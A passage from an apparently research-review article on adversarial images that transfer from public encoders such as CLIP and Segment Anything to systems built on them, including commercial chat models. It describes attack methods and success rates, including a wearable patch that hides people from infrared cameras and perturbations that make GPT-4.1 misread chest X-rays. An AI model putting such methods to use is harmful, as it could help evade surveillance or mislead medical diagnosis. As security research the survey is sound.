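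Hu and colleagues computed their attack using two versions of CLIP, a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L). The table gives the mean IoU of two segmentation systems, SAN and FC-CLIP, each in versions with different encoders.

| Target | Its encoder | Clean images | Attack from ViT-B/16 | Attack from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | ViT-B | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
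| SAN | ViT-L | 57.70 | 14.37 | 26.18 |
| FC-CLIP | ResNet-50 | 51.80 | 8.79 | 5.97 |
| FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |

The target kept little of its accuracy when the attacker's encoder had the same architecture as its own. Attacks made with a different architecture usually did less damage, though still a lot. For example, the ViT-B/16 attack more than halved the score of FC-CLIP with ConvNeXt-L. Two other systems with ViT-B encoders, ZSSeg and ZegFormer, were exceptions, losing slightly more to the ConvNeXt-L attack than to the ViT-B/16 one.

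### Why segmentation and detection suffer most

Systems that produce text were less affected. Under the ViT-B/16 attack, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 54.1% to 37.6%. The CIDEr score of its captions, which measures how well they agree with captions written by people, fell by nearly half.

A segmentation system has to label every part of the picture correctly, and this attack disturbs every part. CAT-Seg's score fell from 46.17 to 22.24 when Hu and colleagues attacked only the class token, which is CLIP's summary of the picture, and to 4.23 when they attacked all the patches as well. Many segmentation and detection systems rely more on the patch features than on the class token, so an attack on the class token alone misses much of what they use.

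A chat model can also guess an answer from the question alone. If a user asks what colour the banana is, "yellow" is a good guess. Hu and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts explain the smaller losses. Pulfer and colleagues got a result consistent with this when they attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions whose answer is neither yes or no nor a number. Part of the gap between tasks therefore comes from scoring, since blind guessing earns about half marks on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing in segmentation.

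The adversarial images harmed object detectors more on classes they had not trained on. Under the ConvNeXt-L attack, performance fell to 29% of its clean level on the 48 classes the detectors had seen in training and to 14% on the 17 they had not. Hu and colleagues expected this, because a detector can recognise a new class only through what CLIP learned about it. But the detectors were already less accurate on the new classes before the attack. Detic, for example, scored 27.81 on new classes and 51.10 on familiar ones. Its correct answers on new classes may have had smaller margins and so been easier to overturn. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

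### What the attack owes to CLIP's training

CLIP was a much more effective surrogate than ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. CAT-Seg scored 24.44 under the attack made with a ViT-B classifier and 4.23 under the attack made with CLIP. FC-CLIP with ConvNeXt-L scored 63.22 on clean images, 40.40 under the classifier-based attack, and 0.62 under the CLIP-based attack.

One more surrogate, a ConvNeXt-L version of CLIP fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, helps to explain why. Hu and colleagues found that attacks made with it worked about as well as those made with the original, leaving FC-CLIP at 1.56. CLIP's initial training therefore matters more to how well an encoder works as a surrogate than the task the encoder learned last, although the comparison doesn't show whether the web-scale data or the matching of images with text makes the difference.

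Not all of these results depend on copied weights. The LAION-trained ViT-B/16 in this comparison has the same scores as the surrogate in the main attack, so the two are presumably the same model. If so, the attack on LLaVA, which contains OpenAI's weights, passed between two encoders that share a training method but no weights. FC-CLIP, the case in which the score fell to 0.93, is better evidence of inheritance. It keeps its encoder frozen, and OpenAI never released a ConvNeXt version of CLIP, so its encoder and the attacker's probably came from the same public release.

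### One perturbation for every image

Hu and colleagues' attack needs a new computation for each picture, which a universal perturbation avoids. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single pattern that would work on pictures, models and tasks that had played no part in making it. They minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

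where $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are different CLIP-type encoders and $\delta$ is the same for every image $x$. This objective uses only each encoder's final output, so it does not matter that the encoders differ in design and in the length of their feature lists.

The more encoders a pattern has to fool, the less it can rely on the quirks of one. But using dozens of encoders in every round would be slow, so Huang and colleagues picked a few each time from a pool of up to 64. They ranked each encoder by

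$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how similar the encoder's clean and attacked features still are, $n_i$ is how often they have used it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet fool, and the second favours those they have neglected. After 1,000 selections, an encoder used 20 times gets a bonus of 0.83, and one used 100 times gets 0.37.

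This selection rule mattered less than the size of the pool. With a pool of 16 encoders, it achieved an average success rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for random picks. A single surrogate achieved 48.4%. Pools of 32 and 64 raised the rate to 73.6% and 75.6%, a smaller gain with each doubling.

The success rate here is the share of its clean score that the target loses, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% is a success rate of 75%. The averages cover zero-shot classification on eight datasets by nine CLIP-type encoders, including five from OpenAI and one trained with SigLIP's loss. With the largest pool, success ranged from 57.1% on STL-10 to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. The encoders lost 71.8% of their accuracy at finding the right caption for an image and 65.8% at finding the right image for a caption. The budget was 12/255, 1.5 times that of Hu and colleagues,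 so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

None of the nine encoders was in the pool, so X-Transfer measures a weakness common to encoders trained like CLIP, whether or not they share weights. It is a worse test of inheritance than FC-CLIP, but the result is more worrying for developers because an attacker does not need to know which CLIP-type encoder a product contains.

Huang and colleagues also added the pattern to pictures given to four chat models. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each model lost with the largest pool. The first two columns are for captions and the last two for questions.

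| Chat model | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

MiniGPT-4 uses the same image encoder as BLIP-2 but a different language model. The same pattern reduced BLIP-2's caption score by about twice the percentage it reduced MiniGPT-4's. On VizWiz, BLIP-2's score fell by 67.3% and MiniGPT-4's by 4.0%. The components a developer adds to an encoder can therefore greatly change how much the encoder's weakness affects the answer.

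To a person, many of the perturbations look like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but CLIP encoders match them with unrelated things such as cheese. Perturbations made with encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures resemble aerial pictures. This supports the view that perturbations exploit patterns in the training data.

### Attacks on features and attacks on tasks

An attack aimed at one task does less damage to other systems that share the encoder than an attack on the encoder's features. Pulfer and colleagues compared both approaches on their DINOv2 encoder with two heads, one for segmentation and one for classification. An attack designed to ruin segmentation lowered the segmentation score from 81.4 to 9.2 and classification accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%. An attack that only pushed the encoder's patch features away from their direction in the clean image lowered the segmentation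 score to 11.6 and classification accuracy to 0.1%. The same approach reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs, from 55.95% to 0.03%.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) presents another such attack, this one on *attention*, the step in which a Vision Transformer updates each image patch with information from the others. The paper demonstrates the attack on CLIP and other Vision Transformers, and adds depth estimation (judging how far away each part of a scene is) to the list of affected tasks.

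Pulfer and colleagues gave their attacker the exact encoder. When they tested attacks made on one encoder against others, using 18 encoders in all, the attacks rarely transferred. Transfer followed no clear pattern, though it was more likely between sizes of the same model family. The 18 encoders had learned from images without text, mostly from ImageNet, and did not include CLIP. The contrast with X-Transfer suggests that CLIP-type encoders resemble one another more than vision encoders do in general, but the comparison is not clean because Pulfer and colleagues used a different attack and only one surrogate encoder at a time.

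They also tested fine-tuned versions of three of the encoders. On DINOv2, accuracy under attack was 0.2% with a frozen encoder, 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. The other two encoders showed the same pattern, so an attack can remain effective after LoRA but largely fail after full fine-tuning.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for CLIP in *Bridging the Task Gap*. They studied DenseCLIP, an object detector whose developers fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP. An attack computed on CLIP cut CLIP's own image-text matching accuracy from 46.24% to 0.1%, but lowered the detector's average precision only from 24.0 to 20.3, a relative loss of about 15%. An attack on the detector cut its average precision to zero but left CLIP's accuracy at 42.08%, a relative loss of about 9%. Liu and colleagues emphasise how poorly attacks on models built on CLIP transfer back to it,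 but these figures show weak transfer in both directions.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues' attack made with CLIP broke every detector they tried. One of those detectors, CORA, has a ResNet-50 encoder like DenseCLIP's, and its score on familiar classes fell from 36.81 to 7.13. The results may differ because the attacks had different targets. Liu and colleagues attacked CLIP through its matching task, which depends on a summary of the whole image, while Hu and colleagues attacked the patches. DenseCLIP's fine-tuning probably adds to the difference, though neither group measured by how much.

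Attacks on a detector's answers fail against CLIP because they can exploit the parts that draw boxes, which CLIP lacks. Hu and colleagues saw something similar between two models built on CLIP. When they attacked SAN using its own weights and training loss, its score fell to 7.12, but the same images left CAT-Seg at 38.84. Images made with CLIP alone lowered CAT-Seg to 6.64 and SAN to 6.13, slightly below what the attack on SAN itself achieved. An attack confined to the encoder transfers best because the encoder is what these systems have in common.

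Liu and colleagues then built an attack on both models at once. It divides the budget into 6/255 for the detector and 2/255 for CLIP, and it cut the detector's precision to 5.1 and CLIP's matching accuracy to 0.24%. They report the loss of precision as 78.8% in one comparison and 89.8% in another that appears to use the same settings, so the exact figure is uncertain. This attack also requires the descendant's weights, which a company that sells access to a model would not normally publish.

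### Chat models with newer encoders

Many chat models released since LLaVA contain encoders other than OpenAI's CLIP, and they are no more robust against an attacker who has their encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes attacks on four open models (Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision) using only each model's own image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of its weights. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, at least 93% of the altered pictures led to a description that no longer matched the original, according to a language model that compared the two.

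Making a chat model describe a particular other picture was much harder than making it give any wrong answer. Zini and colleagues paired images at random, so an attack might have to make a model describe a photo of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. At the same budget, the attack succeeded on 41% of pairs with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. Larger budgets raised the rate to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL but did not raise it on Phi-3.5-Vision.

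Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested in *Grounding-Driven Attack* whether CLIP can stand in for these newer encoders. They computed attacks on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, had six open chat models caption the resulting images, and used another model to judge whether each attack had worked. The attacks succeeded on 99.8% of images with OpenFlamingo, 55.4% with LLaVA, and between 33% and 41% with each of InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP-2 and Kimi-VL.

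OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both contain a ViT-L/14 from OpenAI, but LLaVA-1.5, the version in this test, uses the one that OpenAI trained a little further on larger images. The change in image size and the small change in weights may explain the gap between the two models and why the attack failed almost half the time on LLaVA.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also attribute failed transfers to models relying on different parts of a picture. They marked the fifth of each picture that mattered most to CLIP and the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA, then divided the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The average was 0.112. Two random selections of that size would score 0.111, so CLIP's regions did not help predict LLaVA's. When they instead marked the parts that CLIP connects with a written caption, the overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223. Their attack therefore concentrates on the things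 named in a caption.

Their budget of 8/255 is less strict than it sounds because it is an average over the picture. Every pixel may change by 1.6/255, and the rest of the budget goes to the parts that matter. If those parts cover a fifth of the picture and share it evenly, each pixel there may change by 33.6/255. The best earlier attack in their comparison succeeded on 46.0% of pictures with LLaVA and on 28% to 32% with the four newer or less similar models. Some of the improvement over it may come from these larger local changes.

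An attack on a chat model does not have to target its image encoder. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) computed universal perturbations through a complete chat model that accepts several pictures at once. They trained the perturbations to make the model draw on the altered pictures when it processed the unaltered ones. Such a failure would come from the language model as much as from the encoder, so replacing CLIP might not fix it.

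### Commercial systems

Zhang, Bai and colleagues used a stronger attack against commercial models. They computed it on three CLIP encoders together and varied the picture during the computation so that the result would depend less on the picture's exact form. The attack succeeded on 80.0% of pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 66.8% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4. These rates are higher than those for most of the open models because the attack was stronger, so they do not show that commercial models are weaker. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4o but resisted the attack no better.

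These results show that an attacker with free, public encoders can mislead closed products. They are not evidence that the products inherited anything from CLIP, because neither company has published which image encoder these models use, and X-Transfer shows how a pattern can fool a model that shares no weights with the surrogates used to make it. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, to which the figures may not apply.

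Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tried the attack on a medical task, in which GPT-4.1 classified 100 chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity. It misclassified 61% of the attacked images. In one example, it confidently diagnosed lung opacity from the clean image and COVID-19 from the attacked one, and described findings to match. The 61% is hard to interpret because they do not give GPT-4.1's error rate on the clean X-rays, and a general-purpose chat model may get many of them wrong without any attack.

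### A patch for infrared cameras

The attacks described so far alter a digital file. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed one that a person can wear. It targets vision-language models for infrared cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. They made these models by using LoRA to adapt released ones, including four CLIP-type encoders, to infrared images. The attack is a patch shaped like a grid of curved lines, a quarter as wide as the person is tall. It has no perturbation budget, so the patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

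The method starts from the features of ordinary infrared pictures of people. These features vary with pose, distance and clothing, but mostly along a limited set of directions. The search favors patches that move the features in any other direction, so that the result no longer resembles a person in any pose. The attacker can read the encoder's features, which a commercial service would not normally expose, but not its weights. The search therefore tries many patches and keeps improving the best ones.

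On 300 digital pictures with the patch added, the encoder adapted from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 failed to recognise the person in 94.33% of cases. The best of three older patch designs succeeded in 22.67%. The new patch succeeded in 61.67% of cases on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 48.00% on EVA-CLIP and 34.33% on Meta-CLIP. OpenAI's and Meta's encoders have the same ViT-L/14 architecture and were adapted with the same procedure, so the difference between 94% and 34% most likely comes from their original training. How vulnerable a system is to this patch therefore depends heavily on which CLIP encoder it uses.

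For the physical test, a volunteer wore the pattern, made from cold patches that show up clearly in infrared, under an outer garment. The camera filmed from about 6 to 13 metres away, indoors and outdoors. Hu, Dong and colleagues report that the adversarial patch still worked under these conditions, though they found limits in real scenes and when the model had defences. Because they designed the patch with features from the adapted models, the 94% does not measure how well a patch made with the released CLIP would work on an infrared model built on it. Hardening an encoder against small changes to every pixel may not help against such patches, since Huang and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders remained vulnerable to patches.

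### Smaller budgets, resizing and compression

An attacker who has the target's own encoder can succeed with very small changes to the image. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma, a typical change of about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel cut its caption score from 131.4 to 16.4, and a change of about 1.4 levels cut it to 33.0. Liu and colleagues' combined attack shows that models built on CLIP can need larger changes. With a budget of 2/255 for the detector and 2/255 for CLIP, it cut CLIP's matching accuracy by 99.8% but the detector's precision by only 15.4%. Most results for attacks that transfer from CLIP to a different encoder used budgets of 8/255 or 12/255, and these attacks would probably be weaker at 2/255.

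Resizing is a bigger obstacle, because most systems scale a picture to a fixed size before processing it. Pulfer and colleagues say that their attack does not withstand resizing or flipping. Hu and colleagues allowed for this by randomly rescaling the picture while computing the attack, and much of their success across architectures depended on it. Their ConvNeXt-L attack lowered the score of FC-CLIP with a large ResNet encoder from 60.53 to 7.07 with rescaling, but only to 41.82 without it. Against FC-CLIP with the matching ConvNeXt-L encoder, the score was close to zero with or without rescaling. Their corresponding figures for the ViT-B/16 attack are less reliable, because six of the seven exactly repeat the results of another experiment.

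Compression matters just as much, since websites often recompress uploaded photographs. Pulfer and colleagues found that classifiers cope with JPEG compression, but they tested clean pictures, so their finding does not show whether a perturbation would survive. Compression discards fine detail, which may include a perturbation of a few brightness levels. An attacker could prepare for that by including compression in the computation, much as Hu and colleagues did with rescaling.

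## Adversarial images made with Segment Anything against its descendants

Attacks on systems built on Segment Anything (SAM) usually target its image encoder. Developers fine-tune that encoder and keep much of what it learned, but they often train the small prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch for their own task. An attack that relies on SAM's original decoder may then fail because the new system doesn't use that decoder. Every mask also depends on the image encoder's features, whatever the prompt.

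Attacks computed for a particular prompt work on a much narrower range of prompts. Attack-SAM, a 2023 method, stops SAM from masking an object when the user clicks on one known point. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, aimed it at the centre of a region and then clicked on a random point within it. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, the new mask still had a mean IoU of 20.56 with the original. Computing the attack with a grid of clicks across the region lowered this to 2.99.

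Computing an attack on more clicks does not make it effective against other kinds of prompt. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that perturbations computed for clicks or boxes had little effect on masks requested in words, and that one computed for words had little effect on boxes. They also tried a version of Attack-SAM that covers the whole picture with clicks, often 400, but SAM's smallest model still scored 68.07 mean IoU. Their own attack, which targets the encoder's features and uses no prompt, lowered the score to 51.53. Lu and colleagues want artists to be able to use such attacks to stop people cutting objects out of their pictures.

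### Three descendants and an attacker who has only SAM

Xia and colleagues tested whether someone with only the public SAM can fool models that other people fine-tuned from it. Their attacker does not know the target's task or training data and cannot query the target. The attacker needs the image itself, because the method computes a new perturbation for each image.

One target is SAMed, the LoRA-tuned model for CT scans, which uses SAM's smallest encoder. The other two are the shadow and camouflage models, which add adapters to SAM's largest encoder. All three have fully retrained decoders. Each attack ran for ten rounds with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

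The table gives each target's score under attacks computed on SAM. The Dice score is out of 100. The structure score is out of 1 and measures how well the shape of the predicted mask matches the true one. An attacker wants to lower both and raise the shadow error.

| Attack | Organs (Dice) | Shadows (error) | Camouflage (structure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Standard | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
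| Best of four other earlier attacks | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.366 |
| Standard with universal start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| Standard with gradient noise | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| Xia and colleagues' full attack | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

The standard attack pushes the encoder's output features as far as it can from those of the clean picture. Xia and colleagues add two things to it. One is the *universal start*, a pattern computed in advance on SAM's largest encoder, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and 10,000 from SAM's training data. The pattern is meant to disturb most photographs and to be adaptable to a new one in a few more rounds. For each new picture, an extra step shifts its average features towards those of natural photographs, and the ten rounds begin from there.

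The other addition is the random noise that imitates fine-tuning. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the attacked and the clean output of layer $i$, in an encoder with $m$ layers. The standard attack maximises the size of $\Delta_m$ alone. The new one maximises the size of

$$\Delta_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The added terms make the search favour perturbations that still work when the encoder has changed a little. This costs almost nothing. Once the universal start exists, a picture takes 0.36 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.32 for the standard attack.

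On the CT scans, the noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the standard attack. On shadows, the universal start and the noise improve the attack more together than the sum of their separate effects. This effect was stronger when Xia and colleagues added them to another attack, PGN. The shadow error was 5.16 with PGN alone, 6.46 with the universal start, 10.36 with the noise and 33.98 with both.

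On camouflaged objects, the standard attack did almost as much damage as the full attack. On two other camouflage datasets, an older method called ILPD lowered the structure score slightly more than the full attack did. An attacker hardly needs to account for fine-tuning when the new task is as similar to SAM's own as finding camouflaged objects is, but accounting for it makes a large difference on CT scans, which are much further from SAM's task.

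A weak result from a standard attack is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning has removed a weakness. A developer who tested SAMed with only the standard attack would find that it kept half its Dice score. The full attack, which uses no more information about SAMed, leaves it with about 6%.

Apart from the distance between tasks, SAMed differs from the camouflage model in having a smaller encoder and a different fine-tuning method. The universal start may have helped so little on CT scans because it came from SAM's largest encoder, which SAMed does not use. The shadow and camouflage tasks make a fairer comparison, but their scores measure different things.

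Xia and colleagues did not test a shadow or organ model built without SAM, so their results do not show how much of the damage depends on copied weights. Their tests on SAM's three sizes, which have separate weights, suggest that some of the damage does not depend on them. When they computed the full attack on the smallest model, the largest scored 15.41 mean IoU, compared with 34.96 under the standard attack. What the full attack adds to the standard one therefore made it stronger even without copied weights to exploit. But when they computed both attacks on the middle model, the full attack was slightly less effective than the standard one against the other two sizes.

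### Looking for a region instead of a point

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to more kinds of descendant in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. Their targets include systems that use SAM's original encoder, systems that add adapters and systems that are fully fine-tuned.

They look for a whole region of altered pictures that all disturb SAM. The search begins with one altered picture, $x_0$, and adds others, $x_1$ to $x_{M-1}$, as the corners of a shape. Any weighted average

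$$x = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\omega_m x_m, \qquad \omega_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\omega_m = 1$$

lies inside the shape. With three corners, the shape is a triangle. If every corner stays within the perturbation budget, so does every average. The search rewards shapes in which the average picture moves SAM's features a long way, and it adds a bonus for size. The attacker then picks pictures at random from several such shapes. The idea is that a large region of pictures that fool SAM is more likely to overlap with those that fool a descendant than a single picture is.

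Qin and colleagues used 40 photographs from SAM's training data, while Xia and colleagues used 20,000 to prepare the universal perturbation their attack starts from. Qin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 12.7% over earlier attacks on five datasets, and they call SAM a "single-point risk" for the systems built on it. The percentage compares their attack with earlier ones, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy each descendant lost. This limitation matters most for fully fine-tuned systems, because Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks on the DINOv2 encoder largely failed after full fine-tuning.

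### Smaller and modified versions of SAM

Developers have also released general-purpose variants of SAM, which differ in what they take from the original. Of the four described here, only HQ-SAM contains a copy of SAM's image encoder. It keeps SAM's trained weights and adds small parts that draw finer outlines. MobileSAM has a small encoder that learned to imitate the output of SAM's largest one, and EfficientSAM's encoders learned by reproducing SAM's features. FastSAM has a different architecture and learned from 2% of SAM's training images.

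Shen and colleagues attacked all four with perturbations computed on SAM's smallest model. They randomly strengthened and weakened coarse and fine detail in the picture while computing the perturbations, so that these would depend less on the model used. Adding this step lowered the score of SAM's largest model under attack from 40.75 to 9.34 mean IoU. The table gives scores for 200 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

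| Target | What its image encoder takes from SAM | Mean IoU under attack |
|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM, small | The attacked encoder | 2.61 |
| HQ-SAM, medium | SAM's middle encoder | 22.60 |
| HQ-SAM, large | SAM's largest encoder | 29.50 |
| MobileSAM | Imitation of its features | 57.01 |
| EfficientSAM-S | Imitation of its features | 11.62 |
| FastSAM-S | Training images only | 25.74 |
| FastSAM-X | Training images only | 55.38 |

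The small HQ-SAM, which has the attacked encoder, lost almost all of its score, while MobileSAM kept more than half, as expected if the attack depends on copied weights. But the parts added to the encoder seem to matter too, because SAM's own middle and largest models scored only 4.40 and 9.33 under the same attack, well below the HQ-SAM versions with the same encoders.

EfficientSAM scored very low without sharing the encoder's weights, but it may not be a real counterexample. Its score hardly changed with the size of the perturbation, from 11.80 at 2/255 to 11.38 at 16/255. If the perturbation were causing the failures, an eightfold increase should have made them noticeably worse. EfficientSAM may already have disagreed with the reference masks on clean pictures, but Shen and colleagues give no clean scores for these variants.

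FastSAM gives a stronger reason not to treat a low score as proof of inheritance. Lu and colleagues computed their attack on SAM's smallest model, but in their test on 1,000 images that model still scored 51.53 mean IoU under attack, while FastSAM scored 28.83. *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model* (Liu, Shen and Zhao, 2024) reports the same pattern with a stronger attack, with scores of 26.64 for the smallest SAM and 5.32 for FastSAM. Lu and colleagues suggest that FastSAM is fragile because it was trained on so little data. It may also score lower on clean images, but neither group reports its clean score.

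Liu and colleagues' attack was also far more effective than Lu and colleagues' against SAM's larger models, with the same budget of 8/255. It lowered the middle model's score to 28.63 and the largest model's to 30.98, compared with 66.07 and 68.96 for the earlier attack. Liu and colleagues' attack pulls the picture's features towards those of a coloured map in which large objects are cut into blocks and small ones are enlarged. Their own comparisons suggest that the map contributed less to the improvement than randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the picture during the computation, which lowered the middle model's score from 69.98 to 33.38. Adding the map to an attack that already used these transformations lowered scores by only another two to four points. Random rescaling had a similarly large effect when Hu and colleagues attacked systems built on CLIP.

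The direction in which an attack moves an image's features also affects whether it transfers. Lu and colleagues compared pushing the features away from their original values with pulling them towards those of another photograph. Both methods changed the features of the model used to compute the attack, but only the pull changed another SAM model's features by a similar amount. They argue that a direction leading away from natural images may have no meaning in another model, while a real photograph has much the same meaning in both.

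Pushing features away still worked very well on Xia and colleagues' camouflage model, possibly because it contains the attacked encoder's weights and is therefore affected by directions that would be meaningless in a separately trained encoder. Attacks also often transfer poorly between separately trained models outside the SAM family, as *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports for conventional segmentation models.

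### The online version

Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked pictures to Meta's public SAM website, which resisted the attack better than the copies they ran themselves. Some pictures fooled it, but clicking on certain points in the attacked region still produced a good mask. Shen and colleagues suspect that the site processes pictures before segmenting them or has some other countermeasure.

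Liu and colleagues show examples of their attack working on the same site, whether SAM was prompted with clicks or boxes or outlined everything by itself. Their perturbation budget was 4/255, half of Shen and colleagues'. If the site resizes pictures, the random scaling in their method may explain the difference. Neither group gives a success rate for the site, so these examples show that the attack can work, but not how often.

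### SAM 2 and its memory

SAM 2 has a different image encoder, so it does not contain the weights that attacks on the original SAM exploit. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five existing attacks on both models with a perturbation budget of 10/255. DarkSAM, a universal attack designed to make SAM segment nothing, cut the original model's score by 98.25% but SAM 2's by only 22.26%.

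Zhou and colleagues trace the difference partly to SAM 2's reuse of the first frame's prompt throughout a video. To test how much this helps, they computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to every later frame. SAM 2 still followed the object fairly well, even at a perturbation strength of 32/255. They say the stored prompt may keep directing the model to the object. They also acknowledge that SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data may have made it more robust, and the test does not separate these explanations.

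When Zhou and colleagues altered one frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2's memory of the earlier, clean frames helped the model segment the altered frame. When they altered the earlier frames instead, the corrupted memory noticeably harmed the mask for the current frame, so memory can make a lasting disturbance worse.

Their own attack uses this by adding one pattern to every frame, trained to make the features of each altered frame differ from those of the one before. As the video goes on, the features also drift further from those of the first frame, where the user gave the prompt. *Robust SAM* (2025) reports another successful attack on SAM 2, based on a method that works with both clicks and boxes. SAM 2's resistance to DarkSAM therefore doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks designed for it.

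### SAM 3 and SAM 3.1

Researchers can mean two things when they say that an attack carries over from one generation of models to the next. They may add the same pixel changes to the new model's input, which tests whether the two models share a weakness. Or they may run the same procedure again on the new model, using its weights. If this works, it shows that the new model is vulnerable to the same procedure, but not whether it inherited the weakness from the old model.

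Wang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for SAM 3, then added it unchanged to pictures given to SAM 3.1. The average precision of SAM 3.1's masks fell from 45.75 to 13.66, a loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3 itself.

This is the clearest case of a perturbation carrying over from one release of Segment Anything to another. Wang and colleagues attribute it to similarities in the models' image features, scoring and masks, but they did not test how much of it depends on copied weights. The test was also small, with 100 images from each of five datasets, although they drew the samples three times and averaged the results.

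They also reran six older methods on SAM 3, each with the same training pictures and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the average precision of SAM 3's masks. They computed all the perturbations in the table on SAM 3, so the figures don't measure transfer from an older model.

| Method | Originally designed for | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 59.43 |
| DarkSAM | SAM | 59.52 |
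| Shen and colleagues' grid of clicks | SAM | 58.46 |
| UAPGD | General use | 57.75 |
| Zhou and colleagues' video attack (2025) | SAM 2 | 56.82 |
| *Robust SAM*'s attack | SAM | 47.54 |
| Xia and colleagues' feature attack | SAM and its descendants | 21.76 |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | SAM 3 | 18.73 |

Xia and colleagues' method comes within about three points of an attack designed for SAM 3. It doesn't use prompts or masks, so it needs little adaptation when they change. Wang and colleagues' attack also depends heavily on the image features. Removing the part that disturbs those features weakened the attack more than removing any other part. Retraining SAM 3's head on attacked images recovered only about two points.

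Attacking the features does not guarantee success, since the 2025 video attack also does that and had little effect here. Attacking SAM 3's presence score is not enough either, although that score affects every candidate object. When Wang and colleagues' attack targeted only the presence score in SAM 3's decision about the concept, precision stayed at 57.34. Targeting only the candidates' own scores lowered precision to 37.45, and targeting both gave the full effect.

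The older methods may have done poorly partly because Wang and colleagues ran them so briefly. Zhou and colleagues also recomputed older attacks in their 2026 work on SAM 3, and some did far more damage. The video attack lowered SAM 3's mean IoU on images from 81.65 to 11.58, and Shen and colleagues' grid-of-clicks attack lowered it to 23.01. Only Attack-SAM and DarkSAM remained weak, lowering it to 70.24 and 74.30.

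Wang and colleagues made 200 updates, two for each of 100 pictures. Zhou and colleagues went through 1,500 frames fifteen times, which gives 22,500 updates if each frame produced one. They also allowed a larger perturbation budget, 10/255. That could matter a good deal, because Wang and colleagues' own attack barely worked at 4/255, where precision was 56.73, and almost destroyed the masks at 16/255, where it was 5.81. The two groups also used different scores and pictures, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most. But the comparison does make it unsafe to conclude that SAM 3 resists most of the older methods.

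Zhou and colleagues' new attack is even stronger. On videos with text prompts, it lowered SAM 3's mean IoU from 68.48 to 0.00 and SAM 3.1's from 68.73 to 1.32. EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM models, fell from 73.52 to 12.50.

Zhou and colleagues use "transfer" mainly for perturbations that they trained on one dataset and tested on others. They appear to have computed a separate perturbation for each model, in which case these figures do not measure transfer between models. In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on shared weaknesses, perturbations made for one of the three models also lowered the scores of the others.

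Extra clicks help SAM 3 a little. Under the new attack, its average score on three video datasets was 7.45 with one click and 20.58 with four. Without the attack, it scored 83.09 with four clicks. A user who keeps correcting a bad mask will therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy.

### Damage that outlasts the attack

SAM 3 also uses a memory to process video, so an altered frame can affect the clean frames that follow. Wang and colleagues tested this with the perturbation they had computed on still images. They added it to the start of 15-frame clips from 50 videos and measured precision only on the unaltered frames.

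| Altered frames | Clean frames measured | Precision without attack | Precision after attack |
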